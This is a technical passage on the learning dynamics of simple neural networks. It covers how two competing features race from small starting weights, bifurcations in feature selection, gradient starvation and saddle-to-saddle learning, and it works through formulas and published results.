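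*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) compares two-layer networks with one-layer networks, which learn differently. In a one-layer network, the learned amount of each mode obeys dβ/dt = s − β, so a network that starts at zero has learned the same fraction of every mode at any given time. For two features, the difference x = β1 − β2 obeys dx/dt = δ − x, which is the linear part of the tilted equation with h = δ and r = −1. A one-layer network therefore has a constant tilt but no instability, and x always settles at δ.

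### How far the assumptions can be relaxed

The aligned starting weights are a mathematical convenience. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect standard networks to start in the balanced state that this kind of theory assumes. Saxe and colleagues tested ordinary random starts by simulating a linear network with 32 hidden units. They trained it on 32 input patterns, each associated with 1,000 output properties arranged in a hierarchy, with initial mode strengths of about 10^(−6). The simulated modes followed the predicted curves closely enough for the formula to be a reasonable approximation. The modes of a network with a nonlinear (tanh) hidden layer did too, although they warned that this agreement probably depends on the task. Repulsion between modes caused some delay, which they measured over 100 random starts.

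The inputs don't have to be perfectly uncorrelated either. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, extended the two-layer solution to inputs whose main directions of variation nearly match the input directions of the modes, and bounded the resulting error. They checked this condition on several classification data sets and judged it reasonable. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, give a related test. The closed-form solution applies if the matrix of similarities between the input examples commutes with the corresponding matrix for the outputs, meaning that they can be multiplied in either order with the same result.

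Rubruck and colleagues also show that a network with a bias term, a learnable constant added to its hidden units, first learns to give the average output for every input and only then begins to distinguish examples. They found this phase in linear networks, convolutional image networks and human learners. When labels of +1 and −1 are equally common, the average is zero, so there is no constant to learn and the race between the features can begin at once.

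The solution also covers inputs whose variance isn't 1, in which case the growth rate is the covariance between feature and label. Multiplying a feature by 1.1 leaves its correlation with the label unchanged but makes its path grow 10% faster, so comparing s1 with s2 requires features on the same scale. This effect of scale is a simple linear counterpart of the availability that Hermann and colleagues varied by enlarging the circle.

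### A pitchfork in the sign of the weights

On the line a = b = w, the two equations become one:

dw/dt = w(s − w²) = s w − w³.

This is exactly the symmetric pitchfork equation, with w in place of x and the strength s in place of r. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) derives the pitchfork form for critical points of a loss that stays the same when one coordinate changes sign, if certain coefficients are not zero. That result holds only near the critical point, whereas the equation here is exactly cubic at any distance from it. When s is positive, the stable states are w = +√s and w = −√s.

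The states +√s and −√s give the same learned amount, because the minus signs in the two layers cancel: (+√s)² = (−√s)² = s. The fork is therefore a choice between two sets of weights that compute the same function, and the network uses the feature to the same extent and in the same direction on either branch.

Starts away from the line a = b also go to one branch or the other. Let w = (a + b)/2 and v = (a − b)/2. Adding and subtracting the two weight equations gives

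dw/dt = w(s − β) and dv/dt = −v(s − β), with β = w² − v².

The sign of w never changes, so the sign of a + b at the start determines the branch, as Saxe and colleagues note in an appendix. For example, a path that starts with a = 0.01 and b = −0.02 has w = −0.005, so it ends with both weights negative. The product ab is negative until a crosses zero, so the network briefly uses the feature with the wrong sign.

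This pitchfork stays symmetric for every data set, because the loss depends on a and b only through their product, and reversing both signs leaves it unchanged at any strength. The predictive gap therefore can't appear as an h in this equation. Larger linear networks have the same symmetry. *The loss surface of deep linear networks* (2018) proves that reversing all the weights into and out of one hidden unit turns one solution of the gradient equations into another. With two features there are two such pitchforks, one for each path, and all four combinations of signs produce the same output, so the choice between features has to come from a comparison between the paths.

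### The race near zero

While the weights are small, β is negligible compared with s, and the equations for w and v become linear. The amplitude w grows as e^(st) and the mismatch v shrinks as e^(−st), so after a short time a path behaves as if it had started with a = b = w. The better feature's amplitude grows as e^(s1 t) and the worse one's as e^(s2 t), so the predictive gap is the difference between their growth rates.

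*Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (2021) describes the same early behaviour in a related problem, reconstructing a matrix from measurements. The first gradient steps from a small random start are almost identical to power iteration, an algorithm that finds the strongest direction of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by that matrix. Each multiplication enlarges the strong directions more than the weak ones, but it cannot add a direction that was missing from the starting vector.

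This differs from the constant tilt. If w1 and w2 are both positive, the difference x = w1 − w2 obeys

dx/dt = s x + δ (w1 + w2)/2,

where s is the average of the two strengths. The push from the gap is proportional to the weights themselves, so it almost vanishes near zero and grows along with them. If both amplitudes start a hundred times smaller, the push starts a hundred times smaller too. A constant h would have become a hundred times larger relative to the starting imbalance.

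While both weights are small, ln(|w1|/|w2|) increases at the constant rate δ. An amplitude that starts near α takes about (1/s) ln(1/α) to become large, so the gap adds about (δ/s) ln(1/α) to the logarithm during the race. The better feature becomes large first if this gain exceeds the worse feature's head start.

The arrival times give the same condition. For small β0, the half-learning time of feature i is about (1/si) ln(√si/|wi|), where wi is its starting amplitude. When the strengths are close to 1 the factor √si can be dropped. Comparing the two times and keeping the leading terms in the gap, the better feature arrives first when

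(δ/s) ln(1/α) > ln(|w2|/|w1|),

with both amplitudes taken at the start. For α = 0.01 and a relative gap of 5%, the left-hand side is 0.23. The worse feature then needs a starting amplitude about 1.26 times that of the better one to arrive first. With a gap of 20% it needs about 2.5 times.

In the example with strengths 0.7 and 0.6, suppose the better feature starts with an amplitude of 0.01 and the worse one with 0.03. The worse feature is then half learned at t = 5.4, while the better one still reaches that point at t = 6.3. The worse feature is learned first because its starting amplitude is three times as large, which outweighs the relative gap of about 15% in strength.

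The main published ingredient of this condition comes from Gidel and colleagues. They allow each mode its own starting scale, and find that a mode of strength s that starts at e^(−m) becomes large at about time m/s. If every mode has the same starting scale α, and α tends to zero while time is rescaled to match, the learning curves turn into steps that occur strictly in order of strength. They also prove a similar result for gradient descent with small finite steps. As α tends to zero, log(1/α) grows without bound, so any gap in strength, however small, eventually outweighs a fixed ratio of starting amplitudes.

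### The probability that the better feature arrives first

Now let the two starting amplitudes be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation α. The ratio of two such draws follows the Cauchy distribution, which gives a simple formula for the size of the ratio:

P(|w2/w1| < k) = (2/π) arctan(k).

The race condition requires this ratio to be less than e raised to the power (δ/s) ln(1/α), which equals α^(−δ/s). The probability that the better feature arrives first is therefore

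P = (2/π) arctan(α^(−δ/s)).

No published paper appears to state this formula, but it follows in a few lines from Saxe and colleagues' solution. The formula assumes one hidden unit per path and omits corrections of order δ/s that don't grow as α shrinks. For strengths of about 0.7, the omitted factor √s changes ln(1/α) by less than 0.2.

| Starting scale α | Gap 1% | Gap 5% | Gap 10% | Gap 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
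| 0.1 | 50.7% | 53.7% | 57.3% | 64.2% |
| 0.01 | 51.5% | 57.3% | 64.2% | 75.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.2% | 60.8% | 70.4% | 84.3% |
| 10^(−6) | 54.4% | 70.4% | 84.3% | 96.0% |

Squaring α has the same effect as doubling the gap, because only the product (δ/s) ln(1/α) enters the formula. This is why the same percentages recur in the table. When this product is small, P is about ½ + (1/π)(δ/s) ln(1/α). At a starting scale of 0.01, each percentage point of relative gap therefore raises P by about 1.5 percentage points.

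Chance has so much influence because the ratio of two normal draws varies widely. In half of all runs, one starting amplitude is at least 2.4 times the other. For the better feature to arrive first in 95% of runs, α^(−δ/s) must be at least 12.7. This requires a starting scale of about 3 × 10^(−6) when the gap is 20%, and about 10^(−22) when it is 5%.

Wider paths reduce the influence of chance. If each path contains N hidden units, a and b become vectors, and the amplitude is the length of a vector of N random numbers. Such lengths vary much less than a single number does, and the logarithm of the ratio of two of them has a standard deviation of about 1/√N when N is large. Suppose the gap is 5% and the typical starting length stays at 0.01. The better feature then arrives first in 57% of runs with one unit per path, in about 76% with 10 and in about 99% with 100. The arctangent formula is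 therefore the case in which luck matters most. (These figures still assume that the paths are separate. In a fully connected network, both features use the same hidden units.)

### How clear the order is

The network may learn the better feature only slightly earlier than the other. With equal starts and strengths near 1, the better feature leads by about (δ/s) ln(1/α) units of time, while each learning curve takes about 2.2 units to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value. For α = 0.01 and a 5% gap, the lead is 0.23, about a tenth of the rise time, so the network learns the two features almost together. For α = 10^(−6) and a 20% gap, the lead is 2.8, so for a period the network relies mainly on the better one.

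Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied when the stronger feature nearly reaches its final value before the weaker one has changed much, which they call incremental learning. In their simplest model, each feature again has its own chain of weights, but every chain starts at the same value, so the stronger feature always leads. They proved that incremental learning with two layers requires a starting value exponentially small in 1/(s1/s2 − 1), and that gradient descent with finite steps has a similar requirement. The requirement is much weaker with more layers.

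The S-shaped curve implies that two nearly equal features are learned one after the other only if the learned amounts start extremely small. For the better feature to reach 90% of its final value before the worse one reaches 10%, they must start below about 10^(−11) if the better feature is 20% stronger, and below about 3 × 10^(−40) if it is 5% stronger. Gissin and colleagues conclude that incremental learning is possible in two-layer models but hard to see in practice. In their example with strengths of 12, 6, 4 and 3, changing the starting scale made no noticeable difference to the two-layer curves.

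A trained nonlinear network can also follow these curves when the differences in strength are large. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a network on several parity tasks, which they call skills. Each example includes a code for its task, and the answer depends on whether three specific bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Their simplified model represents each skill with its own product of two weights. Since only one skill is relevant to any example, the skills don't interfere, and each follows the same S-shaped curve at a rate proportional to how often it occurs.

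Nam and colleagues compared the model with a two-layer nonlinear network of 1,000 hidden units. The network had to discover each parity rule, whereas the model had the rules built in, so they slowed the model by a factor of 22, which they fitted to a network trained on one skill. With only this adjustment, the model predicted when the network learned each of five skills, averaged over at least ten runs. Slowing every skill by the same factor leaves δ/s unchanged, so it doesn't affect the race condition. The results support the model's learning curve and its prediction that stronger features are learned first. But because the most frequent skill was about three times as common as the second, they can't show how often the weaker of two nearly equal features wins because of the starting weights.

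### The final state contains both features

In the two-path model, the network can learn the worse feature first, but this doesn't prevent it from learning the better one. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, counts the critical points of the loss by the input-output function the network computes. With two modes there are four critical points, where the network has learned neither mode, only the first, only the second, or both. The first three are saddles and the last is a minimum. A network that has learned only one feature is therefore still unstable, because the loss falls as soon as it begins to learn the other.

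The choice variable x = β1 − β2 follows a different course here than in the tilted pitchfork. In the example with strengths 0.7 and 0.6 and a threefold head start for the worse feature, x begins just below zero and falls to about −0.15 at t = 5.4. It then rises through zero as the network learns the better feature, and settles at +0.1, the predictive gap. If both amplitudes start at 0.01, x peaks at about +0.25 near t = 7.1 and then falls to the same +0.1.

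The percentages in the table therefore describe the order of learning. They also predict which feature a network mainly relies on, but only if training stops while one feature is still well ahead. If training continues, every run ends with β1 = s1 and β2 = s2, except those that start with an amplitude of exactly zero. The two competing final states of the tilted pitchfork don't appear here because neither feature slows the learning of the other.

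## When competition between features produces a fork

Correlated features can correct some of the same errors, so once a network has learned one, it gains less from the other. One extra term in the equation for each path adds this effect:

dβ1/dt = 2β1(s1 − β1 − cβ2) and dβ2/dt = 2β2(s2 − β2 − cβ1).

The *suppression ratio* c is how strongly a learned feature slows the other, divided by how strongly it slows itself. When c = 0, the features follow the independent paths.

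To follow the choice, let S = β1 + β2 be the total learned amount and let x = (β1 − β2)/(β1 + β2). This version of the choice variable runs from −1, when the network uses only the worse feature, to +1, when it uses only the better one. Dividing each equation by its own β and subtracting gives

d/dt ln(β1/β2) = 2[δ + (c − 1)S x].

Since x is the hyperbolic tangent of half this logarithm, it changes at ½(1 − x²) times the logarithm's rate:

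dx/dt = (1 − x²)[δ + (c − 1)S x].

The tilt is the predictive gap δ, and the instability is r = (c − 1)S. If c is greater than 1, an imbalance x grows once it passes the boundary x = −δ/r. If c is less than 1, r is negative and competition moves the two features back towards a fixed mixture.

At the start of training, S is almost zero, so r is too. Only the tilt acts at this stage, and ln(β1/β2) rises at the constant rate 2δ, as in the race between independent paths. The instability develops as the network learns. With strengths of 0.7 and 0.6 and c = 1.5, the boundary enters the range of x only when S passes 0.2. At the unstable mixture of the two features, S is 0.52 and the boundary is at x = −0.385.

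The worse feature wins permanently only if the state β1 = 0, β2 = s2 is stable. Near that state, β1 grows at the rate 2(s1 − c s2), which is negative only when

s1/s2 < c.

The worse feature therefore can't keep a lead permanently unless c exceeds 1 by more than the relative gap. In the example, s1/s2 is 1.17, so c = 1.5 is large enough. If the better feature starts with an amplitude of 0.01, the worse one wins permanently when it starts at 0.03 but loses when it starts at 0.02. When c is well above s1/s2, the arctangent formula for the race approximates the selection probability, because the feature that gets ahead stays ahead.

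### Differences from the standard pitchfork

With no gap, the equation becomes dx/dt = r x − r x³. The outer states are at ±1 for every positive r, not at ±√r as in the normal form, because the same factor r multiplies both terms. At r = 0 both terms vanish, so every value of x is a resting state. The reduction to the normal form that Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov describe doesn't apply here, because it requires a nonzero cubic term at the critical point.

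A positive gap also breaks the diagram differently than in the normal form. For r below −δ, the network settles on a mixture at x = δ/|r|. Between −δ and +δ, the only stable state is x = 1. Above +δ, the disfavoured state x = −1 is also stable, and it is fully separated from x = 1 as soon as it becomes stable. When the tilt is small, the normal form requires a much larger r for a disfavoured state to persist. With a tilt of 0.01, r must reach 0.088 in the normal form but only has to exceed 0.01 here. A small predictive gap therefore gives little protection against the disfavoured state once c is above 1.

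### Correlated features under squared loss

The value of c has to come from the loss. Take two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, each with its own two-layer path. Up to a constant, the average squared loss is

½β1² + ½β2² + ρβ1β2 − s1β1 − s2β2.

Its slope with respect to β1 is β1 + ρβ2 − s1, and for a balanced path, β1 changes at a rate of −2β1 times this slope. This gives the competition equation with c = ρ. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the worse feature can't win permanently in this model.

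Rescaling the features doesn't change the conclusion. If their variances are v1 and v2 and their covariance is κ, two competing final states can exist only if κ² exceeds v1v2, which is impossible for any pair of variables. The loss is a bowl-shaped function of β1 and β2, so it has only one minimum unless the features are exact copies.

When the square has a strength of 0.8, the circle has a strength of 0.7, and their correlation is 0.56, the network ends with a weight of 0.59 on the square and 0.37 on the circle, whatever positive weights it starts from. The weights differ by δ/(1 − ρ), so correlation magnifies the effect of the gap in strength. Here the square is 14% stronger than the circle but receives 62% more weight.

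Competition can still delay the losing feature for a long time. Suppose the strengths are equal and the network has already learned one feature, so that β1 = s. The other feature's amplitude then grows at the rate s(1 − ρ), compared with s when it has no competitor. At ρ = 0.56 growth is 2.3 times slower, and at ρ = 0.95 it is 20 times slower.

Suppose two equally strong features, with s = 0.75 and ρ = 0.95, start with amplitudes of 0.03 and 0.01. By t = 6, the total learned amount has reached about 90% of its final value, but the leading feature still has about nine times the weight of the other, an imbalance of x = 0.8. The imbalance takes almost 70 more units of time to fall to x = 0.1. Someone who judged the run by its loss would stop it long before then and wrongly conclude that the network had chosen the leading feature.

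Features that are exact copies have ρ = 1 and δ = 0, so both terms in the equation for x vanish and the ratio β1/β2 never changes. With one hidden unit per path and normally distributed starting weights, one copy ends with at least 85% of the total weight in half of all runs. The split is permanent and depends on the seed, but it isn't a fork, because any division between the copies is possible and nothing drives the network towards an extreme.

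*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) describes a related effect between the hidden units of a nonlinear network. When two units respond similarly, after allowing for the other units, the training signal for each contains the other's activity with a negative sign. The theorem shows that similar units push each other apart, much as the −ρβ terms do here, but not that either unit eliminates the other.

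### Weight decay and depth

Weight decay, a common addition to the loss, penalises large weights. Suppose each path multiplies L equal weights w, so that β = w^L, and weight decay adds ½λw² to the loss for each weight. The total penalty for a path is then ½λL β^(2/L). This penalty grows in proportion to β when L = 2, but less than proportionally when L is larger. In deeper networks, the penalty is therefore smaller when one feature has all of the same total β than when two features share it.

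For equal strengths, the state β1 = β2 = b is a resting point when

s = (1 + ρ)b + λ b^(2/L − 1).

To test its stability, raise one learned amount by a small u and lower the other by u. The squared loss rises by (1 − ρ)u², while the cost of the weights changes by −λ(1 − 2/L) b^(2/L − 2) u². The equal state is therefore unstable when

λ(1 − 2/L) b^(2/L − 2) > 1 − ρ.

At L = 2 the left-hand side is zero, so weight decay never makes the equal state unstable. It only subtracts λ from both strengths. In this example, if λ exceeds 0.57, the network drops the circle and keeps the square regardless of where it starts.

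With three or more layers, the split is abrupt. The next term in the expansion, proportional to u⁴, has a negative coefficient when L > 2, and allowing the total weight to adjust makes it more negative. Nothing near the equal state stops an imbalance from growing, so the fork is subcritical. With L = 3, s = 0.75 and ρ = 0.5, the equal state loses stability when λ reaches 0.236, where each feature has a learned amount of 0.25. Beyond that point, the network jumps to a state where the learned amount is about 0.44 for one feature and zero for the other.

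The one-feature states are stable well before the equal state becomes unstable. In a three-layer network, a small path obeys approximately

dw2/dt = w2²(s2 − ρβ1) − λw2.

The second path grows only if its weight w2 is greater than λ/(s2 − ρβ1), and learning the first feature raises this threshold. With λ = 0.01 and the same s and ρ, the threshold is 0.013 before the network has learned either feature and 0.026 once it has learned one. If the first path starts with weights of 0.03 and the second with weights of 0.016, both begin to grow, but the second path's weights have reached only about 0.019 when the network finishes learning the first feature. Weight decay then shrinks them to zero. If the starting weights are swapped, the network learns the second feature instead.

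Squared loss can therefore produce a lasting choice between equally good features, provided that the network has at least three layers, weight decay and a small enough start. The suppression ratio is only 0.5 in this example. The condition c > 1 belongs to the two-layer equation, and depth changes that equation. (All these thresholds are short derivations for separate paths. A fully connected network may behave differently.)

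### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy rather than squared loss. For labels of +1 and −1, let the margin m be the label times the network's output. The loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the example's weight in the gradient is 1/(1 + e^m), which is the network's probability for the wrong label. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore adds almost nothing to the gradient. Once the network learns a feature that is enough to classify most examples this way, little gradient remains for learning another.

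*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. It considers a class in which one feature appears in every example and another in only some. The more frequent feature reduces the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

The slowdown can be calculated easily if the two features' errors are independent. Suppose the network has learned only the square, which is right with probability p = 0.9. The best weight for the square under cross-entropy is ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2.2. At that weight, the push towards the circle is 4p(1 − p) = 36% of its initial value. Squared loss gives the same factor. If the square is right 99% of the time, the factor falls to 4%.

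However, as long as both features sometimes fail, the loss has a single minimum at finite weights. In this example, the minimum is at weights of 2.20 for the square and 1.73 for the circle. Like squared loss, cross-entropy is bowl-shaped in β1 and β2, so in the two-layer path model the network eventually learns both features.

The delay is extreme when one feature is perfect. No finite weight is optimal for that feature, so β1 keeps growing while the gradient shrinks. As long as β2 is small, its logarithm grows at s2 times the rate of the logarithm of β1, so β2 is proportional to β1^(s2). Suppose β1 starts at 0.0001 and β2, for a feature that is right 85% of the time, starts at 0.000001. After about 30 units of time, β1 reaches 5, but β2 is only about 0.002. β2 doubles only when β1 reaches 13.5, which takes about 28,000 units. β2 keeps growing, but too slowly to notice in an ordinary training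 run.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) finds a similar division into stages for a nonlinear network. The proof analyzes the first phase using a simplified loss, which stays close to the true loss while the network's outputs are small. In the second phase, the outputs are too large for that approximation, so the proof has to use the actual cross-entropy gradient. In the path model, too, features begin to interfere only when the outputs become large enough to change the weights of the examples.

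### The theory of starvation and its corrections

The best-known theory of gradient starvation comes from *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020). It applies to very wide networks, whose outputs are almost linear functions of the weights during training. A feature in this theory is a direction obtained from a singular value decomposition of the network's gradients across the training examples. Its strength is the corresponding singular value, not its correlation with the label. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the trained network's response to feature 2.

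The derivation gives each training example a variable between 0 and 1 that measures how much the example still contributes to the gradient. Features that occur in the same examples couple these variables. Pezeshki and colleagues solve the case where each feature belongs to a single example and then add a small coupling. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when the loss includes weight decay.

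Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem concerns the final state, but it doesn't describe a fork. In the linear regime, cross-entropy with weight decay has only one minimum, and every starting point leads to it. One feature can end up weaker because another is strong, but the random initial weights can't determine which one. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that starvation "could slow down the learning of certain features".

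In one of their experiments, the neglect of a feature looks more permanent. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved groups of points. When the researchers shifted the groups slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to produce a curved boundary. The plotted decision boundaries are averages over ten runs, and the horizontal coordinate was much easier to use, so the experiment doesn't test whether chance can determine which of two equal features a network uses.

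They also proposed a remedy, *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs. The penalty discourages very large margins, so examples keep contributing to the gradient. In the linear theory, it removes the coupling between features entirely. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label in training but usually contradicts it at test time. The researchers had access to the test environment when they chose the settings for spectral decoupling and for the methods they compared it with.

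The low accuracy without the remedy isn't clear evidence of starvation, because a network that had learned both features fully would also fail the test. In training, colour predicts the label correctly about 85% of the time on average, and the digit's shape 75%. With the best weights, 1.73 for colour and 1.10 for shape, the network would follow colour whenever the two disagreed.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) challenged the explanation in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input always equaled the label, another agreed with it 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and the rest were noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was about 10^(−9), but the model did worse than chance when the researchers reversed the relation between the large input and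 the label. The model had used the large input to fit most of the training examples and the noise inputs to fit the exceptions.

Puli and colleagues attribute this to the *maximum margin*. On data that a linear model can classify perfectly, gradient descent with cross-entropy converges to the direction that gives the largest minimum margin for a given total size of the weights. Using a large input requires only a small weight. They prove that the maximum-margin solution relies more on the large input than on the perfect one if the exceptions are sufficiently rare and the large input is sufficiently large.

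The preference for the less reliable feature persists with longer training, so a slowdown alone can't explain it. But the maximum-margin direction is unique, and gradient descent approaches it from any starting point, so the model prefers this feature in every run because of the feature's scale. Puli and colleagues' result therefore depends more on the feature's availability than on chance.

They also show that their simple data set violates the assumption in the lemma on which Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem depends, but spectral decoupling still works on it. They explain this by arguing that the penalty favours equal margins on all examples, which a feature that is sometimes wrong can't provide. In the linear task with fewer inputs than examples, they prove that a model with exactly equal margins uses only the perfect feature.

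Some papers use "gradient starvation" for an effect that involves no suppression. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) derives it from a quadratic approximation of the loss, in which directions with small curvature improve much more slowly than directions with large curvature. Each direction evolves independently in that approximation, so a direction with small curvature would improve just as slowly without the others. To detect competition, an experimenter has to compare how fast a network learns a feature with and without the other feature present.

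### Networks in which an early lead may last

*Modality Competition* (2022) makes such a comparison for networks that process two kinds of input in separate branches and combine them at the end. It explains theoretically why joint training can produce a worse network than training on the better input alone. With only one kind of input, nothing competes with it, and the network learns its features. "Competition", the paper's term for the joint case, fits the equations here, but a difference in performance doesn't by itself show that c exceeds 1, because a long delay could produce the same result in a training run of ordinary length.

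Another candidate is the softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so raising one share lowers the others. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) studies a small model that multiplies these shares by trainable values. Under gradient flow, the shares tend to concentrate on a few entries. For cross-entropy, the paper also proves a "no-crossing" property, which restricts how one coordinate can overtake another. A component that keeps early leads and drives shares towards the extremes has the main properties needed for a lasting fork. The result doesn't establish whether such a component behaves like the equation for x with a constant c.

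### Two competing modes with noise

Physicists have studied the case of strong suppression in detail. Tarlie and McKane, in *Unstable decay and state selection*, consider two patterns that grow from an unstable state and compete, as happens in a fluid heated from below. With s1 and s2 for the growth rates and w1 and w2 for the amplitudes, their equations are

dw1/dt = s1 w1 − g w1 w2² − q w1³ + ξ1(t)
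dw2/dt = s2 w2 − g w2 w1² − q w2³ + ξ2(t),

where g measures how strongly each pattern suppresses the other, q how strongly it limits itself, and ξ1 and ξ2 are independent white noises of intensity D. Without noise, setting β = w² and q = 1 turns them into the competition equations with c = g. In general c = g/q. The conditions that Tarlie and McKane need for two competing outcomes reduce to c > s1/s2, the same condition as above.

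The equations describe downhill motion from a peak at w1 = w2 = 0. Four valleys lead away from it, one for each sign of each amplitude, with a saddle between each neighbouring pair. A run's outcome is effectively settled once it passes a saddle, long before it reaches the bottom of a valley. Tarlie and McKane therefore set q to zero, which makes c infinite but hardly changes the landscape near the saddles.

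Their method calculates the most likely path from the peak into each valley and the fluctuations around it. The first version required them to fit the distance along the valley at which they measured the flow. McKane and Tarlie, in a longer paper also called *Unstable decay and state selection*, removed the fitted distances and obtained the probability that pattern 1 wins:

P = 1/(1 + ζ D̃^σ), with D̃ = 2gD/(s1 s2) and σ = (s1² − s2²)/(2 s1 s2).

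The factor ζ is a combination of gamma functions that depends only on s1/s2, and it is close to s1/s2 when the growth rates are nearly equal. McKane and Tarlie checked the formula by simulating many runs with s2 = 1, g = 1 and D = 0.01, and s1 varied from 1 to 3. They describe the agreement as "good, but not perfect", and say it remained imperfect at weaker noise.

McKane and Tarlie also tried a shortcut that resembles the race calculation. It ignores the interaction until the amplitudes reach the typical size of the saddle, then assigns each run to a valley by which side of a straight line it is on. A rough version gives P = 1/(1 + D̂^ρ') and a more careful one gives P = (2/π) arctan(D̂^(−ρ')), where D̂ = gD/(s1 s2) and ρ' = (s1 − s2)/s1. Both mostly overestimated the simulated probability, and the more careful version was less accurate. They concluded that the noise and the nonlinear terms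 interact too closely for such a calculation to work.

An algebraic error appears to cause part of the failure. The ratio of the two typical amplitudes grows as e^((s1 − s2)t), and inserting the paper's value for the time of the choice gives an exponent of ρ'/2 rather than ρ'. With that correction and a starting scale of √D̂, the arctangent agrees with the formula for the race between independent paths when the gap is small.

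The corrected shortcut still fails when the gap is large, because the line that separates the two outcomes isn't straight. Without noise and with q = 0, the quantity

s2 ln|w1| − s1 ln|w2| − (g/2)(w1² − w2²)

stays constant along every run, as differentiating it confirms. Its value at the saddle therefore defines the exact boundary, which is curved near the peak. Weak noise matters only while the amplitudes are very small, where it gives each of them a random normal factor, z1 or z2. Pattern 1 then wins when

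s1 ln|z2| − s2 ln|z1| < (δ/2)[ln(1/D̂) − 1].

The table compares these calculations for s2 = 1, g = 1 and D = 0.01.

| Calculation | s1 = 1.2 | s1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rough shortcut | 69% | 93% |
| Arctangent as printed | 73% | 96% |
| Arctangent with corrected exponent | 62% | 83% |
| McKane and Tarlie's formula | 64% | 93% |
| Curved boundary | 62% | 91% |

For nearly equal growth rates, the curved boundary gives the probability that the faster pattern wins as P ≈ ½ + (1/2π)(δ/s)[ln(1/D̂) − 0.42]. McKane and Tarlie's formula gives ½ + ¼(δ/s)[ln(1/D̃) − 1], which rises faster as the noise weakens. With a 5% gap and D̂ = 10^(−6), the faster pattern wins 65% of the time under their formula and 60% under the curved boundary. This difference may explain why their formula didn't match simulations exactly at weaker noise.

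Both calculations assume additive noise of equal strength on the two amplitudes. McKane and Tarlie note that if the strengths differ, rescaling the amplitudes equalizes the noise but makes the suppression unequal, so unequal noise can bias the choice, as it can in Nicolis's model.

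## Saddle-to-saddle learning and the effect of depth

The race between two features is a simple case of *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, a general account of training from small weights. The account covers any number of features, and parts of it extend to deeper and nonlinear networks. Its best-known conclusion is that the data alone determine the order of learning when the starting weights are small enough. For two nearly equal features, the weights must be extremely small for this to hold in a two-layer network, and in some deeper networks it doesn't hold at any starting scale.

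### From one saddle to the next

Setting every weight to zero gives a saddle in the networks considered here. Each weight's gradient contains other weights as factors, so every gradient is zero there, but the loss falls if the weights along a whole path from input to output start to grow. Small random weights place the network close to this saddle. The loss barely changes while some combination of weights grows from a tiny value, then drops quickly once that combination is large. Learning slows again near a second saddle, where the network fits the labels as well as it can with what it has learned so far. Then another combination grows, and the process repeats until the network reaches a minimum, so the loss curve looks like a staircase.

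For the square and the circle, with strengths 0.8 and 0.7 and a correlation of 0.56, the average squared loss of the two-layer path model falls in two steps. It drops from 0.50 to 0.18 at the saddle where the network has learned only the square, then to 0.13 at the minimum, where it has learned both. At that saddle, β1 = 0.8 and β2 = 0, so the circle's amplitude grows at the rate 0.7 − 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.25, about a third of its original rate.

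### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network gives each input feature its own product of two weights, so the two-path model is its two-feature case. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, described the training path of such a network as the starting scale α tends to zero. The wait at the first saddle grows in proportion to ln(1/α), so they measured time in units of ln(1/α). In these units, the path tends to a sequence of instantaneous jumps between saddles. An algorithm computes the saddles and jump times from the data.

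The competition equations show how the algorithm works. Let the push on feature i be si − βi − ρβj. Dividing the equation for βi by βi shows that ln βi changes at twice this push. If the learned amount βi starts near α², ln βi must increase by about 2 ln(1/α) before βi becomes large. Feature i therefore appears when its push, accumulated over time and divided by ln(1/α), reaches 1.

While the network stays at zero, the push on each feature is constant and equal to its strength. The accumulated push on the square reaches 1 at rescaled time 1/0.8 = 1.25, when the circle's total is 0.875. Learning the square then reduces the push on the circle to 0.252, so the remaining 0.125 takes another 0.50 units and the circle appears at 1.75.

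The runner-up's progress during the first wait matters when the two features are nearly equal. When the first feature appears, the runner-up has completed a fraction s2/s1 of its own wait, or 95% if it is 5% weaker. Pesme and Flammarion point out that a common simplification, in which the network follows the direction of steepest negative curvature anew at each saddle, can't be right in their setting because it ignores the progress each feature made at earlier saddles.

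Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, had proved a similar result under a stronger restriction. He noted that the equations are the Lotka–Volterra equations of ecology, which describe the populations of interacting species. His theorem requires features that correlate positively with the output and negatively, or not at all, with one another. For two features of variance 1, his formula for the total training time becomes

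(1 − ρ)/(s2 − ρs1) · ln(1/α),

which also gives 1.75 for the circle and the square if one inserts their positive correlation. Berthier's proof doesn't cover that correlation, but Pesme and Flammarion's does. They require only that the data satisfy a general-position condition, which holds with probability 1 for data from a continuous distribution.

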